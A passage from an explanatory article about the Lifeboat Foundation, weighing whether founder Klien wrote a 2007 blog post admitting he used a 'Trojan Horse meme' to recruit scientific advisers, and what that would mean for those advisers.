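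The foundation doesn't seem to have made a public statement about him. Removing his biography was reasonable, but outsiders would have learned far more about its vetting than they did from the arrest if the foundation had explained how he joined and whether it would check people differently afterwards.

### The "Trojan Horse" text

Advisers may also not have known what they were endorsing. On 13 August 2007, the blog of Pamela Geller, an American anti-Islam activist, carried a guest post under Klien's name. It described science as a religion that would soon be capable of "mass human sacrifice" and argued that no extraterrestrial civilisation had survived it. The author wrote that he had built the foundation "with a Trojan Horse meme", presenting its goals in the language of science to gather enough resources for at least some people to survive. He gave the opening of the mission statement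 as an example.

When Loosemore's criticism drew wider attention to the passage in 2011, some readers doubted that Klien had written it. One had found a 2007 article on Geller's blog in which Klien discussed the "Religion of Science" but not Trojan horses, and wondered whether Geller had altered his text. Another thought it would be mad to announce a deception in public and leave the announcement online for years. The passage is now usually cited to a copy of the post archived in January 2008, which would rule out a later forgery but not a change by Geller at the time. Klien doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied writing it.

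The mission statement's shift from relinquishment to scientific advancement fits the passage. But Klien could have had an innocent reason for it, since many of the scientists he was inviting would have disliked the older wording.

If the passage is genuine, it matters most for advisers who joined because they wanted science to move faster. They would have lent their names to a founder who feared where science was heading and had chosen his words to win them over. The deception would have been limited, because the foundation was open about wanting space arks.

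At least one adviser, Bentham, hadn't looked into the foundation. Protesting on Beliefnet about Geller's membership of it, he wrote that he knew "little about why the Lifeboat Foundation was established". He also wrote that he didn't know much about Klien and didn't care, though the two had been in contact.
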